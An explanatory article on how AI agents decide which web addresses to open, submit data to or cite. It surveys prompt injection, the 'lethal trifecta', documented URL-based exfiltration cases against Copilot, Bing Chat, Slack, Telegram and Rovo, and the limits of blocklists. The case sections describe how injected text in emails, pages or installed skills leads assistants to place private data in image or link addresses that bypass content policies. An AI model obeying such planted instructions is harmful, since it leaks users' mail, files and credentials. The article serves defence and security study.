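# How AI agents should decide which links to open, submit data to, or cite

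## What a web address reveals and what an agent must decide

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can open web pages, fill in forms, send messages and, in some products, pay for things. On the web, it must repeatedly choose which addresses to use. To find someone a cheap train ticket, it may open a dozen pages, submit a name and card number through a form, and cite two links in its answer. Depending on the choice, a mistake can leak private data, send money to a fraudster, or lead the user to trust an unreliable page.

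Such agents came into wide use only in the second half of 2026. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with its own browser, in the United States on 8 September. By 21 October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up, and about a quarter of them use it on any given day, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*. OpenAI's competing agent, Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan in early December. The agent platform of the Chinese company DeepSeek grew from about 271,000 daily users at the end of September to 1.54 million by early November, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026).

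Website traffic shows the same trend. HUMAN Security, which screens traffic for websites, counted 2.6 times as many agent requests in October as in September. It also reported 7,851% growth in a year for agents that click links and fill in forms, a figure Fortune (2026) repeated in July. That figure can mislead because the growth started from almost nothing. Agents still made up a tiny percentage of traffic in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

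### The parts of an address

MDN's *What is a URL?*, a page in a reference work for web developers, compares a web address (a URL) to a postal one. The domain name is the town, the path is the building, and the parameters at the end are extra information. Like a note written on the outside of an envelope, any data someone adds to the parameters is delivered to the website when the link is opened.

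Take an invented address:

`https://help.example.com/orders/status?number=4471&lang=en`

| Part | In the example | Who decides what stands there |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Whoever writes the link, from a short list of protocols |
| Subdomain | `help` | The owner of example.com, who can create any name |
| Registrable domain | `example.com` | The person or company that registered it |
| Path | `/orders/status` | The owner decides which paths lead to a page, but anyone can write one |
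| Query string | `number=4471&lang=en` | Anyone |

The registrable domain is the part of a web address that someone registers and controls. In example.com it is the last two labels, but in example.co.uk it is the last three, because co.uk is an ending under which people register names. Browsers such as Chromium and Firefox have a built-in list of these endings, called the Public Suffix List, according to web.dev, a documentation site for web developers. The list includes github.io, where many unrelated people publish pages, so example.github.io counts as its own registrable domain.

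The owner of a registrable domain controls every name to its left, so the owner of example.com can create yourbank.example.com without any connection to the bank. Phishing, which means impersonating a trusted party to obtain credentials, data or money, often depends on people reading an address from the left. Browsers separate sites more finely than by registrable domain. They use the origin, which combines the scheme, the host (the full name, including any subdomain) and the port (a number that most addresses omit). This means help.example.com and www.example.com have different origins, although one owner runs both.

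The domain's owner decides what the server does with the path or query string that follows the domain, but can't control what other people write there. If someone adds a made-up parameter to the example address, the order page may well ignore it, but the server still receives it.

### What a request gives away

A fetch is a request for the content at a web address, made by the agent or by software acting for it. To answer it, the server needs the path and the query string, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly record the requested addresses in their logs. Suppose a model writes an address on an attacker's domain with the user's email address in the query string, and the software around the model requests it. The attacker can then read the email address in the log, even if no page comes back. The agent filled in no form and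 sent no message, and its answer to the user may look normal. Security people call this exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it.

The server also sees the network address the request came from and usually the user-agent, a line of text that identifies the requesting software. For a hosted agent, the network address may reveal little about the user. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) likens Muse to a computer on Meta's servers, so a site presumably sees Meta's network and not the user's home connection. This gives the user's location some protection but doesn't protect a secret that the model has put into the web address.

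A site's operator can also use the user-agent to show agents one page and people another. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes a demonstration attack whose hostile page appeared only to visitors that identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude. A person who opened the same link to check it would have seen nothing wrong. Honest sites can't rely on the user-agent to recognise agents either, since requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can carry a generic, Chrome-like user-agent alongside a cryptographic signature, according to the entry *ChatGPT Agent* in the AI Agent Index.

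### Requests that nobody clicked

It would be simpler if every fetch followed from a visible decision to open a link. Many don't.

A redirect is a server's reply that sends the request on to another address. *3xx Redirection*, a section of the web's protocol standard RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines it as a class of reply codes that mean the requesting software must do something further to complete the request. In the common cases the reply includes a new address, and browsers normally go there at once without asking the user. So an agent can request a page on a well-known site and receive content from a site it never chose. OpenAI warns that checking only the starting domain misses this, and that an attacker can sometimes use a reputable site's redirect to send the agent to an address the attacker chose.

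Embedded images also cause web requests. When a chat window displays a picture from the web, software has to fetch it, and the picture's address can carry data like any other address. A model that can place an image in its answer can therefore cause a request without using a browsing tool.

Then there are link previews, the small cards with a title and a picture that messaging apps show under a link. To build the card, something has to fetch the page. These caused trouble well before agents existed. In Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020), an investigation of popular chat apps, the researchers found previews that leaked users' network addresses, exposed links from encrypted chats, and quietly downloaded gigabytes of data. The messaging app Signal took more care. Signal's *I link therefore I am* describes sending preview requests through a proxy, an intermediary that hides the user's network address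 from the previewed site. That design suits a person who shares a link to a news story. It would not help against an address with a secret inside it, because the previewed site still has to receive the address. *Silent Egress* (2026) examines the same feature in agent systems, where automatic previews can send data out while the assistant's visible reply stays harmless. (Egress is any request that leaves the agent's system for the outside network.)

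### How an agent comes to choose an address

The model can reach the network only through the ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness. The model receives one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. It continues that text with either an answer to the user or a tool call, such as a request to open an address. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text, which the model then continues again. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

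When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said that the agent plans dynamically, chooses its own tools, and can approach the same task differently from one run to the next. A developer therefore can't inspect a list of the addresses the agent will open in advance, because none exists. But the developer can put a check in the harness that runs after the model writes an address and before the request is sent. The harness can apply a fixed rule at that point, regardless of what led the model to write the address. It can also track whether each address came from the user, a search result, a page the agent fetched, or the model itself.

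### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The loop is vulnerable when results join the text, because the user's request and a stranger's web page end up in the same sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a paper on data theft from agents, states that a language model does not natively separate instructions from data. If the page contains a command, the model may carry it out. Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that the model takes as an instruction although its user did not write it.

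The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted commands with untrusted input. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many people now confuse it with jailbreaking, in which someone directly persuades a model to produce something embarrassing. Developers who make that mistake tend to dismiss prompt injection, because an embarrassing answer looks like the model vendor's problem, when in fact an attacker can use it to steal from the person using the model.

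Willison thought in June 2025 that a model would very probably obey a hostile command on a page it was summarising. But vendors train models to resist such commands, so the odds vary by product and change over time. His other argument, which has held up better, is that an attacker can phrase the same command in endless ways and needs only one that works. A filter that stops 95% of attempts would count as a failure in web security, and he thinks the standard should be no lower here.

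An obeyed command does the most damage under conditions that Willison named the lethal trifecta:

- the agent has access to private data,
- it reads untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written,
- and it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data.

An attacker can steal a user's data this way only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content that can carry the attacker's command, and has an outward channel for sending the data. An agent that lacks any one of these can still misbehave in other ways.

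Browsing makes the combination hard to avoid because it supplies two of the parts. Every fetch brings in text that a stranger may have written and sends out an address. Memory of the user supplies the remaining part, which is why Willison counts even an ordinary chat assistant with memory and web access as exposed. The new personal agents can reach much more private data. Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that Muse and Dots can reach emails, logins and calendar events, and Muse can also connect to health information. An inbox is particularly risky because it is full of private data and anyone who knows the email address can put text into it.

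Of the three, the outward channel is usually the easiest to cut. Users want the agent to have their personal information and read the web, but few care whether it can request arbitrary addresses. Willison observes that when researchers reported leaks of this kind, vendors usually fixed them by closing that channel. The choice of which address to request is therefore itself a security control.

The trifecta explains how data can be stolen through hidden instructions, but it doesn't cover other failures. An agent can also type a card number into a fake shop that contains no hidden instructions, or repeat a false claim from a page that nobody tampered with.

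### Three decisions, three questions

An agent must decide whether to open a web address, submit data to it, or cite it. Opening the address sends it to the site and loads the page's text into the agent's context. Submitting data deliberately gives the site something more, such as a password, a payment or a medical history. Citing the address passes the link, and usually a claim based on it, to a person who may click the link and believe the claim.

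Opening links is by far the most common action in the available data. Rijo reports that in HUMAN's October figures, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout, although the number of checkout requests roughly doubled that month. The data covers only sites that HUMAN protects, so the proportions elsewhere could be quite different.

People who ask whether a link is "safe" may be asking whether the site's owner is honest, whether this exact address is safe to request given what it might carry and where it might lead, or whether the content is true. The safeguard OpenAI describes addresses the second question. It checks whether the exact address was already public independently of the user's conversation. OpenAI explicitly says that passing this check does not make the page's content trustworthy.

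A leak from January 2026 shows that a site can have an honest owner while an address on it is unsafe to request. A hostile email caused the mail assistant Superhuman to load the address of an attacker's form on Google's own domain, with the contents of the user's other emails included in the address. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, traces the leak to a rule that let the assistant load images from that domain, where Google's forms store data that arrives in an address. Superhuman has since fixed it. Google is an honest owner by any ordinary standard, and if the attacker had put the correct date of a tax deadline on the form, that content would also have been true, but the address would still have been unsafe to request. Conversely, a fraudulent shop's public front page may be safe to fetch, with no private data in the address, even though the owner is dishonest and the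 listed prices are false.

The case also shows that opening a link can submit data, since the assistant sent data to a form merely by loading an image. Still, each decision depends mainly on something different. For opening, the exact address matters most. Before submitting anything, the agent needs to know who owns the site, because whoever runs the server receives the card number even if the address is flawless. Citing depends above all on whether the content is true, but the owner matters there too, because the reader may follow the link and log in.

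## How crafted links have carried data out of AI assistants

Researchers have been reporting leaks like the Superhuman one since 2023. In all of them, software requests a web address that the model has filled with private data. The cases differ mainly in which software makes the request, which can be a browser loading a picture, the assistant's own browsing tool, a chat app building a preview, or a mail program showing a message. Researchers found nearly all the documented leaks and usually told the vendor before publishing, so the cases are better evidence that these attacks are possible than that attackers have used them.

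### Images that load by themselves

Security researcher Johann Rehberger found the image channel in Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT in spring 2023. Chatbots usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. The chat window turns the Markdown into a formatted page and loads any pictures immediately. *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a web page whose text took over Bing Chat when a user started chatting about the page. Placing the text in a comment or an advertisement on someone else's page would also have worked. The model put a summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret that Rehberger had planted on the page, into the address of a picture on his server. Loading the picture sent that data to the server without the user clicking anything.

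Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI a day later. Microsoft acknowledged it and told Rehberger on 15 June that it had been fixed, though a later post on the same blog dates the fix to May. As far as Rehberger could tell from outside, Microsoft had added a content security policy, a list that a website sends to the browser to limit where a page can load images and other material from. Bing Chat's list permitted four Bing addresses, and the earlier attacks stopped working.

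OpenAI had no bug bounty program (a formal scheme for rewarding such reports) at the time, so the discussion ran over email. The outcome was "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. OpenAI considered the loading of images a feature, according to Rehberger's 2023 post *ChatGPT Plugins*. Users do want pictures in answers, but Microsoft had kept them while restricting where they came from.

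ChatGPT stayed open to the attack for eight months. In December 2023 Rehberger could still take a consenting person's conversation in a live demonstration. OpenAI's first countermeasure appeared the next day: before loading a picture, the web app checked with an OpenAI server that the address was safe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the iPhone app had no such check, and that the server approved some addresses on Rehberger's domain while refusing near-identical ones. Small amounts of data could still get out. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts that OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and explained its logic in a 2026 paper. By then researchers had found dozens of similar vulnerabilities in other AI products. Some vendors still gave OpenAI's original answer. In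 November 2025 Willison noted that Google had classed a report of the image channel in Antigravity, its programming tool, as intended behaviour, although Google also listed data leaks there among the known issues it was working on.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

A content security policy protects data only if the sites it allows are safe. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security bypassed the policy in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open a link or approve anything.

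An outsider who can't chat with a company's Copilot can still get text to it by emailing an employee. Before Copilot answers a question, it retrieves relevant material from the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds it to the text the model reads. That material can include a stranger's email. When the user asked an ordinary question about work and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email as relevant, the model read the attacker's instructions alongside internal documents and earlier conversation, all of which were then at risk of being leaked.

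Microsoft had several protections in place, and the researchers found a gap in each. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but it missed an email worded as if it were addressing its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them in Markdown. The content security policy stopped the browser from loading images from unknown sites, but it allowed Microsoft's own domains, and a Teams service on one of them would fetch any address it received. The browser could therefore send a request to that service, and Microsoft's server would then contact the attacker.

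An early version of the attack required the user to click a link. Replacing the link with an image removed that requirement. The researchers also made Copilot omit the hostile email from the sources it cited, so a user who checked them would not have found it.

Aim told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers. Its severity is debatable, since Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

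A year later, the security company Varonis got data out of the same assistant by a similar route. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack through the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise (CVE-2026-42824). This time the user had to click once, on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The search page takes its query from the link's query string, and the model treated any text there as an instruction. Anyone who could write a link could therefore direct Copilot with the access rights of the person who clicked it. That put emails, meeting details and files in SharePoint and OneDrive at risk. Varonis's demonstration took only the subject line of an email, but services often put login codes in subject lines.

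Copilot had a defence against pictures in its answers, which was to convert each answer into harmless plain text once it was complete. But the chat window shows an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser requested the picture as soon as the address appeared, and that request sent the data out before the conversion ran.

The browser still enforced the content security policy, but the policy permitted Bing. Bing's image search fetches any image address submitted to it, so it passed the request on to the attacker, much as the Teams service had done in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak but left Bing on the list.

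Microsoft registered SearchLeak on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical, according to The Next Web. Microsoft patched the flaw on its own servers before Varonis published the details on 15 June. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, treats SearchLeak as a research demonstration and mentions no reports of active exploitation.

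### Requests that the assistant made itself

An assistant that can open web pages can leak data through its own web requests, without loading an image. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes such an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. As with SearchLeak, the user clicked one genuine Microsoft link whose query string contained the attacker's instructions. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a post on the security blog trackr.live, matches the case to CVE-2026-24307.

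Copilot also had a safeguard that could strip sensitive data from an address before fetching it, but it did so only for the first request, so the data went through when Copilot repeated the request. The attacker's server could then answer each request with a new instruction, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would eventually ask for. The exchange continued even after the user closed the Copilot tab. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers extracted the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. According to Red Hot Cyber, Varonis told Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft released the fix on 13 January 2026. The attack did not work on the enterprise version.

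Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another such vulnerability in Copilot Personal. The attack again needed one click on a Microsoft link, but this time the researchers also reached accounts that the user had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail, Google Drive and OneDrive. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. The request that carried the stolen data looked like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a page for a summary. Varonis also found that when a user asked for a summary of a hostile page, the page could write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory while the summary looked normal. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it in the meantime.

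The usual advice to check the domain before clicking would not have helped in these one-click cases. The links used Microsoft's real domain, and the danger was in the query string, which few people read when it is long.

Microsoft may feature in so many of these reports because Copilot has access to so much office data, which makes it attractive to test. Other companies' assistants have leaked data too. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates a zero-click leak from Rovo, an agent made by the business software company Atlassian. The security company's test server received the contents of Jira tickets and Confluence documents, which often hold a firm's project plans and internal notes. The attack worked despite controls that let an organisation restrict Rovo's web search.

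### Link previews in chat apps

Many people now talk to agents through messaging apps, where link previews can leak data in the same way as automatically loaded images. Rehberger described the problem in 2024, using the example of Slack, a workplace chat app that by default previews every link a user or app posts. If a chatbot in Slack reads a hostile page, the page's instructions may lead it to post a link whose address contains part of the earlier conversation. Slack's server then requests the link to generate a preview, which sends that text to the attacker.

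Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explains that developers can easily fix the problem in Slack by turning off link previews for the messages their apps post. But previews stay on by default, so the fix depends on each developer knowing about the problem.

The same problem appeared in 2026 in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people often use through messaging apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw's default setup with the messaging app Telegram was vulnerable. Anything the model knew about the user could leak as soon as its reply arrived, without the user clicking a link. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the receiving site's log contained a name and an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. The fix was again a setting, this time in OpenClaw's configuration file, and PromptArmor confirmed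 that turning off link previews stopped the leak.

Users lose only a thumbnail and a title when link previews are turned off. The harder problem is that turning them off involves two companies, and each can reasonably think the other is responsible. The messaging app has to offer the setting, and the agent's developer has to use it. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to offer the setting for individual chats, so that people could keep previews with friends and turn them off only in the conversation with an agent.

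### Messages that an agent sends to its own user

Vendors often make an agent ask for approval before it sends anything. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks in Microsoft 365, asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that messages to the agent's own user went out immediately, without approval, and that the user had no setting to change this.

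PromptArmor demonstrated that a message can leak files even when it goes to the right person, so the choice of recipient is not enough to justify the exception. The user had installed a skill, a file of instructions for a particular task, without knowing that it contained a prompt injection. When the user later asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected links that let anyone who had them download the user's files. It put these links in the addresses of images in a Teams message. When the user opened the message, Teams loaded the images, which sent the links to the attacker.

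The attack succeeded in all five trials, although only 5 of the skill file's 81 lines were hostile. It worked with Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models at the time, which searched more thoroughly than the default setting and so leaked more documents. Copilot Cowork showed the user a record of its actions that included the Teams message, but even the expanded entry did not show what the message contained.

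Microsoft patched the flaws in its other cases. PromptArmor named no patch for this one, which it described in May 2026 as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug. Administrators can block the download links by stopping people from downloading SharePoint files, but users then can't print or sync those files, or open them in Word and Excel. PromptArmor also warns about scheduled tasks, because people are likely to automate a job like a weekly review, and then nobody is watching when it runs.

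### Evidence of real abuse

None of the Copilot leaks has a known victim, but a theft that looks like ordinary web traffic could go unnoticed. Microsoft is probably in the best position to find such a theft, since its own servers handled many of the requests.

Criminals appear to have become interested in prompt injection. In May, Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, relayed findings from Google and the security company Forcepoint that attackers were using it against working AI systems. In August, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents this way. Developing these tools shows intent, but it isn't evidence that anyone has lost data.

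The newest report, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026), describes three similar methods under the name ReLeak. Its wording doesn't make clear whether ReLeak harmed anyone. The headline refers to hackers and a campaign to steal data from victims, but journalists also use these words when writing about researchers. Ars Technica's account of Reprompt, for example, first referred to hackers and then identified them as Varonis staff. A confirmed theft through a crafted link, with an identifiable victim, remains hard to find.

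Attacks can also fail, even when many people try. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an OpenClaw assistant reveal a secret file by emailing it. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and Irarrázaval suspects that a weaker model would have done worse. The test was also somewhat easier for the assistant than real use, because it had explicit rules against revealing that file and, after about 500 emails, had inferred that it was probably part of a security exercise.

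The Copilot Cowork attack succeeded every time against a newer model from the same company, most likely because the hostile text came from a source the model had more reason to trust. Irarrázaval's assistant was reading emails from strangers who wanted a secret, whereas Copilot Cowork was following a skill that its user had installed, which presented sending links as a normal step in preparing document previews.

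### Why reading the reply would not have helped

| Case | What the user did | What contacted the attacker's server |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Chatted about a web page | The user's browser, loading an image |
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot about work | A Teams server, after the browser requested an image |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a Microsoft link | A Bing server, after the browser requested an image |
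| Reprompt, CoSnitch | Clicked a Microsoft link | Copilot's own web requests |
| Slack and Telegram previews | Received the agent's message | The software that builds the preview |
| Copilot Cowork | Opened a message from the agent | The message window, loading an image |

The assistant's own browsing sent the data only in Reprompt and CoSnitch. In the other cases, a browser, a chat app or one of Microsoft's servers sent it while doing something it also does routinely for harmless content. A rule that covered only the assistant's browsing tool would have missed those cases.

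A person reading the reply would have seen little sign of the leak. The image can be a single transparent dot, according to trackr.live, and the chat window doesn't display its address. In the Copilot Cowork case, the reply in the agent's window was harmless because the images were in a Teams message. Software can do better than a person because it sees the raw address, but it has to act before the data is sent. In the SearchLeak case, the filter handled the finished answer correctly, but the data had already been sent.

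Monitoring the user's computer can also miss such leaks. ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's research mode, sent data from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the user's browser and an employer's security software on that computer might therefore have no trace of it.

trackr.live argues for putting the main defence at the outgoing request. Nobody can list every possible injection, but an agent usually needs to load images from only a few places, and a developer can list those. EchoLeak and SearchLeak show how such a list fails if it contains only domain names. The browser's requests in those attacks went to Microsoft domains that belonged on the list, and the attacker's address was inside the query string.

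## Checking a link against blocklists and reputation scores

The simplest way to check a link is to look it up in a blocklist, a list of addresses or domains known or suspected to be harmful. Anything not on the list is permitted. The harness can run this check before each request with very little overhead. The most widely used list is Google Safe Browsing, which supplies the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Microsoft's Edge uses a separate service, SmartScreen. Those four browsers account for about 93% of browser use, according to *ReDence*, a study of scam websites (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026).

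### How Safe Browsing checks an address

If browsers sent Google every address in full, Google would receive everyone's browsing history. Safe Browsing mostly avoids this with hashes. A hash is a fixed-length number that software computes from a piece of text, and the same text always produces the same number. Google's *Real Time Mode*, part of the documentation for version 5 of the service, gives the procedure:

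1. The software derives several shorter forms of the address by dropping parts of the host and path. For the example address in the first section, they would include `help.example.com/orders/status`, `help.example.com/` and `example.com/`. Google can therefore list a single page or a whole domain.
2. It computes a hash of each form.
3. It looks for these hashes in the Global Cache, a downloaded list of sites that Google considers likely to be harmless. If it finds one, it skips the live query and consults only a downloaded list of threats.
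4. Otherwise it sends Google the first four bytes of each hash, unless it still has a recent answer stored.
5. Google returns the full hashes of all known threats that start with those bytes.
6. The software compares the full hashes itself. A match means "unsafe", and no match means "safe".

Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion combinations. Many URLs share each one, so Google can't tell for certain which URL someone is checking. In Chrome, a relay run by Fastly also hides the user's IP address from Google.

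Chrome's older method checked links against a downloaded threat list and contacted Google only after a match. Chrome updated that list every 30 to 60 minutes, but Google (2024) found that most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes. Google expected live checks to block 25% more phishing attempts, according to Vumetric's *Google Introduces Enhanced Real-Time URL Protection for Chrome Users* (2024).

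Some details of this design suit people better than agents. When the live query fails, the software falls back on the downloaded list. If it finds a match there but can't reach Google to confirm it, Google's *Local List Mode* specifies that it should return "safe". An agent then wouldn't be able to tell an unconfirmed match from a link that passed the check.

Google also planned to let pages load while the live check was still running. That is reasonable for a person, who needs a few seconds to type a password. But a check that finishes after the request is sent is too late to prevent the leaks in the previous section, where the request itself carried the data.

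Developers also have to choose how to query the service. Google's *Overview* describes a simpler method that sends the whole address unhashed, so Google receives any private data the model has written into it. According to pub.dev's *safebrowsing/v5 library*, the free service is for non-commercial use only, so a company selling an agent needs Web Risk, Google's commercial version.

### Phishing feeds and reputation signals

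Some feeds, such as PhishTank and OpenPhish, are open to anyone. Volunteers submit suspected phishing pages to PhishTank and vote on them, while OpenPhish compiles its feed automatically. Both supply data to browsers and other security tools, according to *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022).

A feed can only contain sites that somebody has found. For other sites, a checker can use indirect signals, such as the domain's age. Criminals often register a domain, use it briefly and abandon it. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that domains registered for phishing reached a blocklist a median of 16.3 days after registration. For legitimate domains that criminals had hacked, the median was 86 days.

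An agent that refused every domain less than 30 days old would have avoided more than half of the first group until they were listed, but less than half of the second. It would also refuse every honest business that had just opened a website. Criminals can get around such a rule by waiting, and some already seem to, since the average for their own domains was 206 days.

A valid certificate is a weaker sign of a trustworthy site than many people think. It lets the browser encrypt the connection and confirms that the server belongs to the domain in the address, but it doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest. Kaur and colleagues describe a fake giveaway that used the branding of an American sporting goods chain and eventually asked for a credit card number. The site had a valid certificate from Let's Encrypt, which issues them free to anyone who controls a domain. Public logs record when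 certificates are issued, so a checker can see how long a site has had one.

Popularity is more useful, because few fraudsters own a domain that millions of people visit. Google's Global Cache uses a similar idea to skip the live query for sites that are probably harmless. But most legitimate sites are obscure, and a popular domain may host pages written by people who don't run it.

A reputation score combines several signals into one number, and its accuracy depends heavily on which signals it uses. Kaur and colleagues tested detectors on 1,551 scam sites and 1,500 legitimate ones. URLNet, which uses only the characters in the address, caught 19% of the scams, and about two thirds of the sites it flagged were legitimate. BeyondPhish, which also uses the page's content, domain records and linked social media accounts, caught 70% of the scams, and 87% of its warnings were correct. It was designed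 for fraudulent shops, and it caught 82% of those but only 18% of fake prize draws.

### How much the lists catch

People often say that Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites and takes 4.5 days on average to do so. These figures come from *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), and *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to explain why agents encounter fraudulent sites.

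Lee and colleagues collected 286,237 phishing addresses over five months from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that receives reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. Their software visited each address every 30 minutes until three visits in a row had failed. They then compared the addresses with Google's downloadable threat list, which contained 18.4% of them.

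Google took an average of 4.5 days to list the sites it caught, but a slow minority pulled up that average. The median delay was 5.8 hours, which is still slow when the median phishing site disappeared after 5.5 hours.

The paper also gives a figure of 83.93% but defines it inconsistently, in one place as the share of Google's detections that came after the site had gone offline, and in another as the share of sites that went offline within 4.5 days, Google's average detection delay. The second definition fits the other numbers better and reflects much less badly on Google's detection.

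The study probably understates Chrome's protection, because it used the downloadable list instead of the live check. Live checks shorten the delay, but Google acknowledges that in Chrome's Standard mode they cover only sites it has already confirmed to be unsafe. Enhanced protection, which users have to turn on, also tries to recognise new unsafe sites.

Kaur and colleagues tested Enhanced protection in October 2026. For 28 days they monitored a public certificate log and found 552,809 working websites. An AI system investigated these sites, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 were scams. Chrome flagged 16.3% of the scams at first and 33.0% within a week. The researchers had reported every site to Google immediately, so scams that nobody reports may go undetected more often.

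Detection depended heavily on the type of scam. Chrome initially flagged 44.1% of the sites that tried to steal login details, but only 7.9% of the others. It initially flagged 12.5% of fraudulent online shops, which is a problem for agents because they spend much of their time on product pages.

LayerX, a browser security company, tested browsers on 100 recent phishing pages from sources such as OpenPhish and PhishTank. Chrome blocked 47% and Edge 54%. LayerX sells a competing product, for which it reports 98%, but its figure for Chrome is close to Kaur and colleagues' result for login theft.

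| Test | Sites | Protection | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 286,237 reported phishing addresses | Safe Browsing's downloadable list | 18.4% |
| Kaur and colleagues | 4,042 newly found scams of all kinds | Chrome, Enhanced protection | 16.3% at first, 33.0% within a week |
| LayerX | 100 phishing pages from public feeds | Chrome | 47% |

Using more than one list helps somewhat. Kaur and colleagues also tested SmartScreen and two browser extensions, from Malwarebytes and Norton. Each of the four services initially caught between 15% and 20% of the scams, and together they caught 27.5%. The open feeds did worse in Lee and colleagues' data, where OpenPhish contained about 6% of the addresses and PhishTank contained none. PhishTank's result may be due more to how the researchers matched addresses than to the feed itself.

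These percentages count sites, but some sites harm far more people than others. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked the victims of phishing attacks on a large financial company and found that a small group of campaigns accounted for 89% of the victims. A list that catches the biggest campaigns could therefore protect more people than its coverage suggests. But the average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and security organisations took nine hours to detect it.

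### Why the lists miss so much

Some malicious sites shut down before any blocklist includes them. In Lee and colleagues' data, the median site imitating the US Postal Service lasted 1.8 hours, while Google took an average of 30.5 hours to list sites of this kind.

Redirects make the problem worse, because attackers can change where a link leads after they have sent it. In one campaign against Instagram users, the attackers changed the destination nine times in 24 hours. Lee and colleagues found 1,994 groups of addresses that relied heavily on redirects. Google had detected 189 of these groups but had listed the final destination in only 29 of them. A harness should still check every address in a chain of redirects, to catch the few destinations that Google has listed.

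Phishing pages on hacked sites and free hosting are hard to block for a different reason. Lee and colleagues could explain why some phishing domains disappeared, and about 45% of those were on web hosting services such as Wix. Blocking the whole service would also block its honest customers. Google can list the individual page or subdomain instead, but the attacker can then create another one for free.

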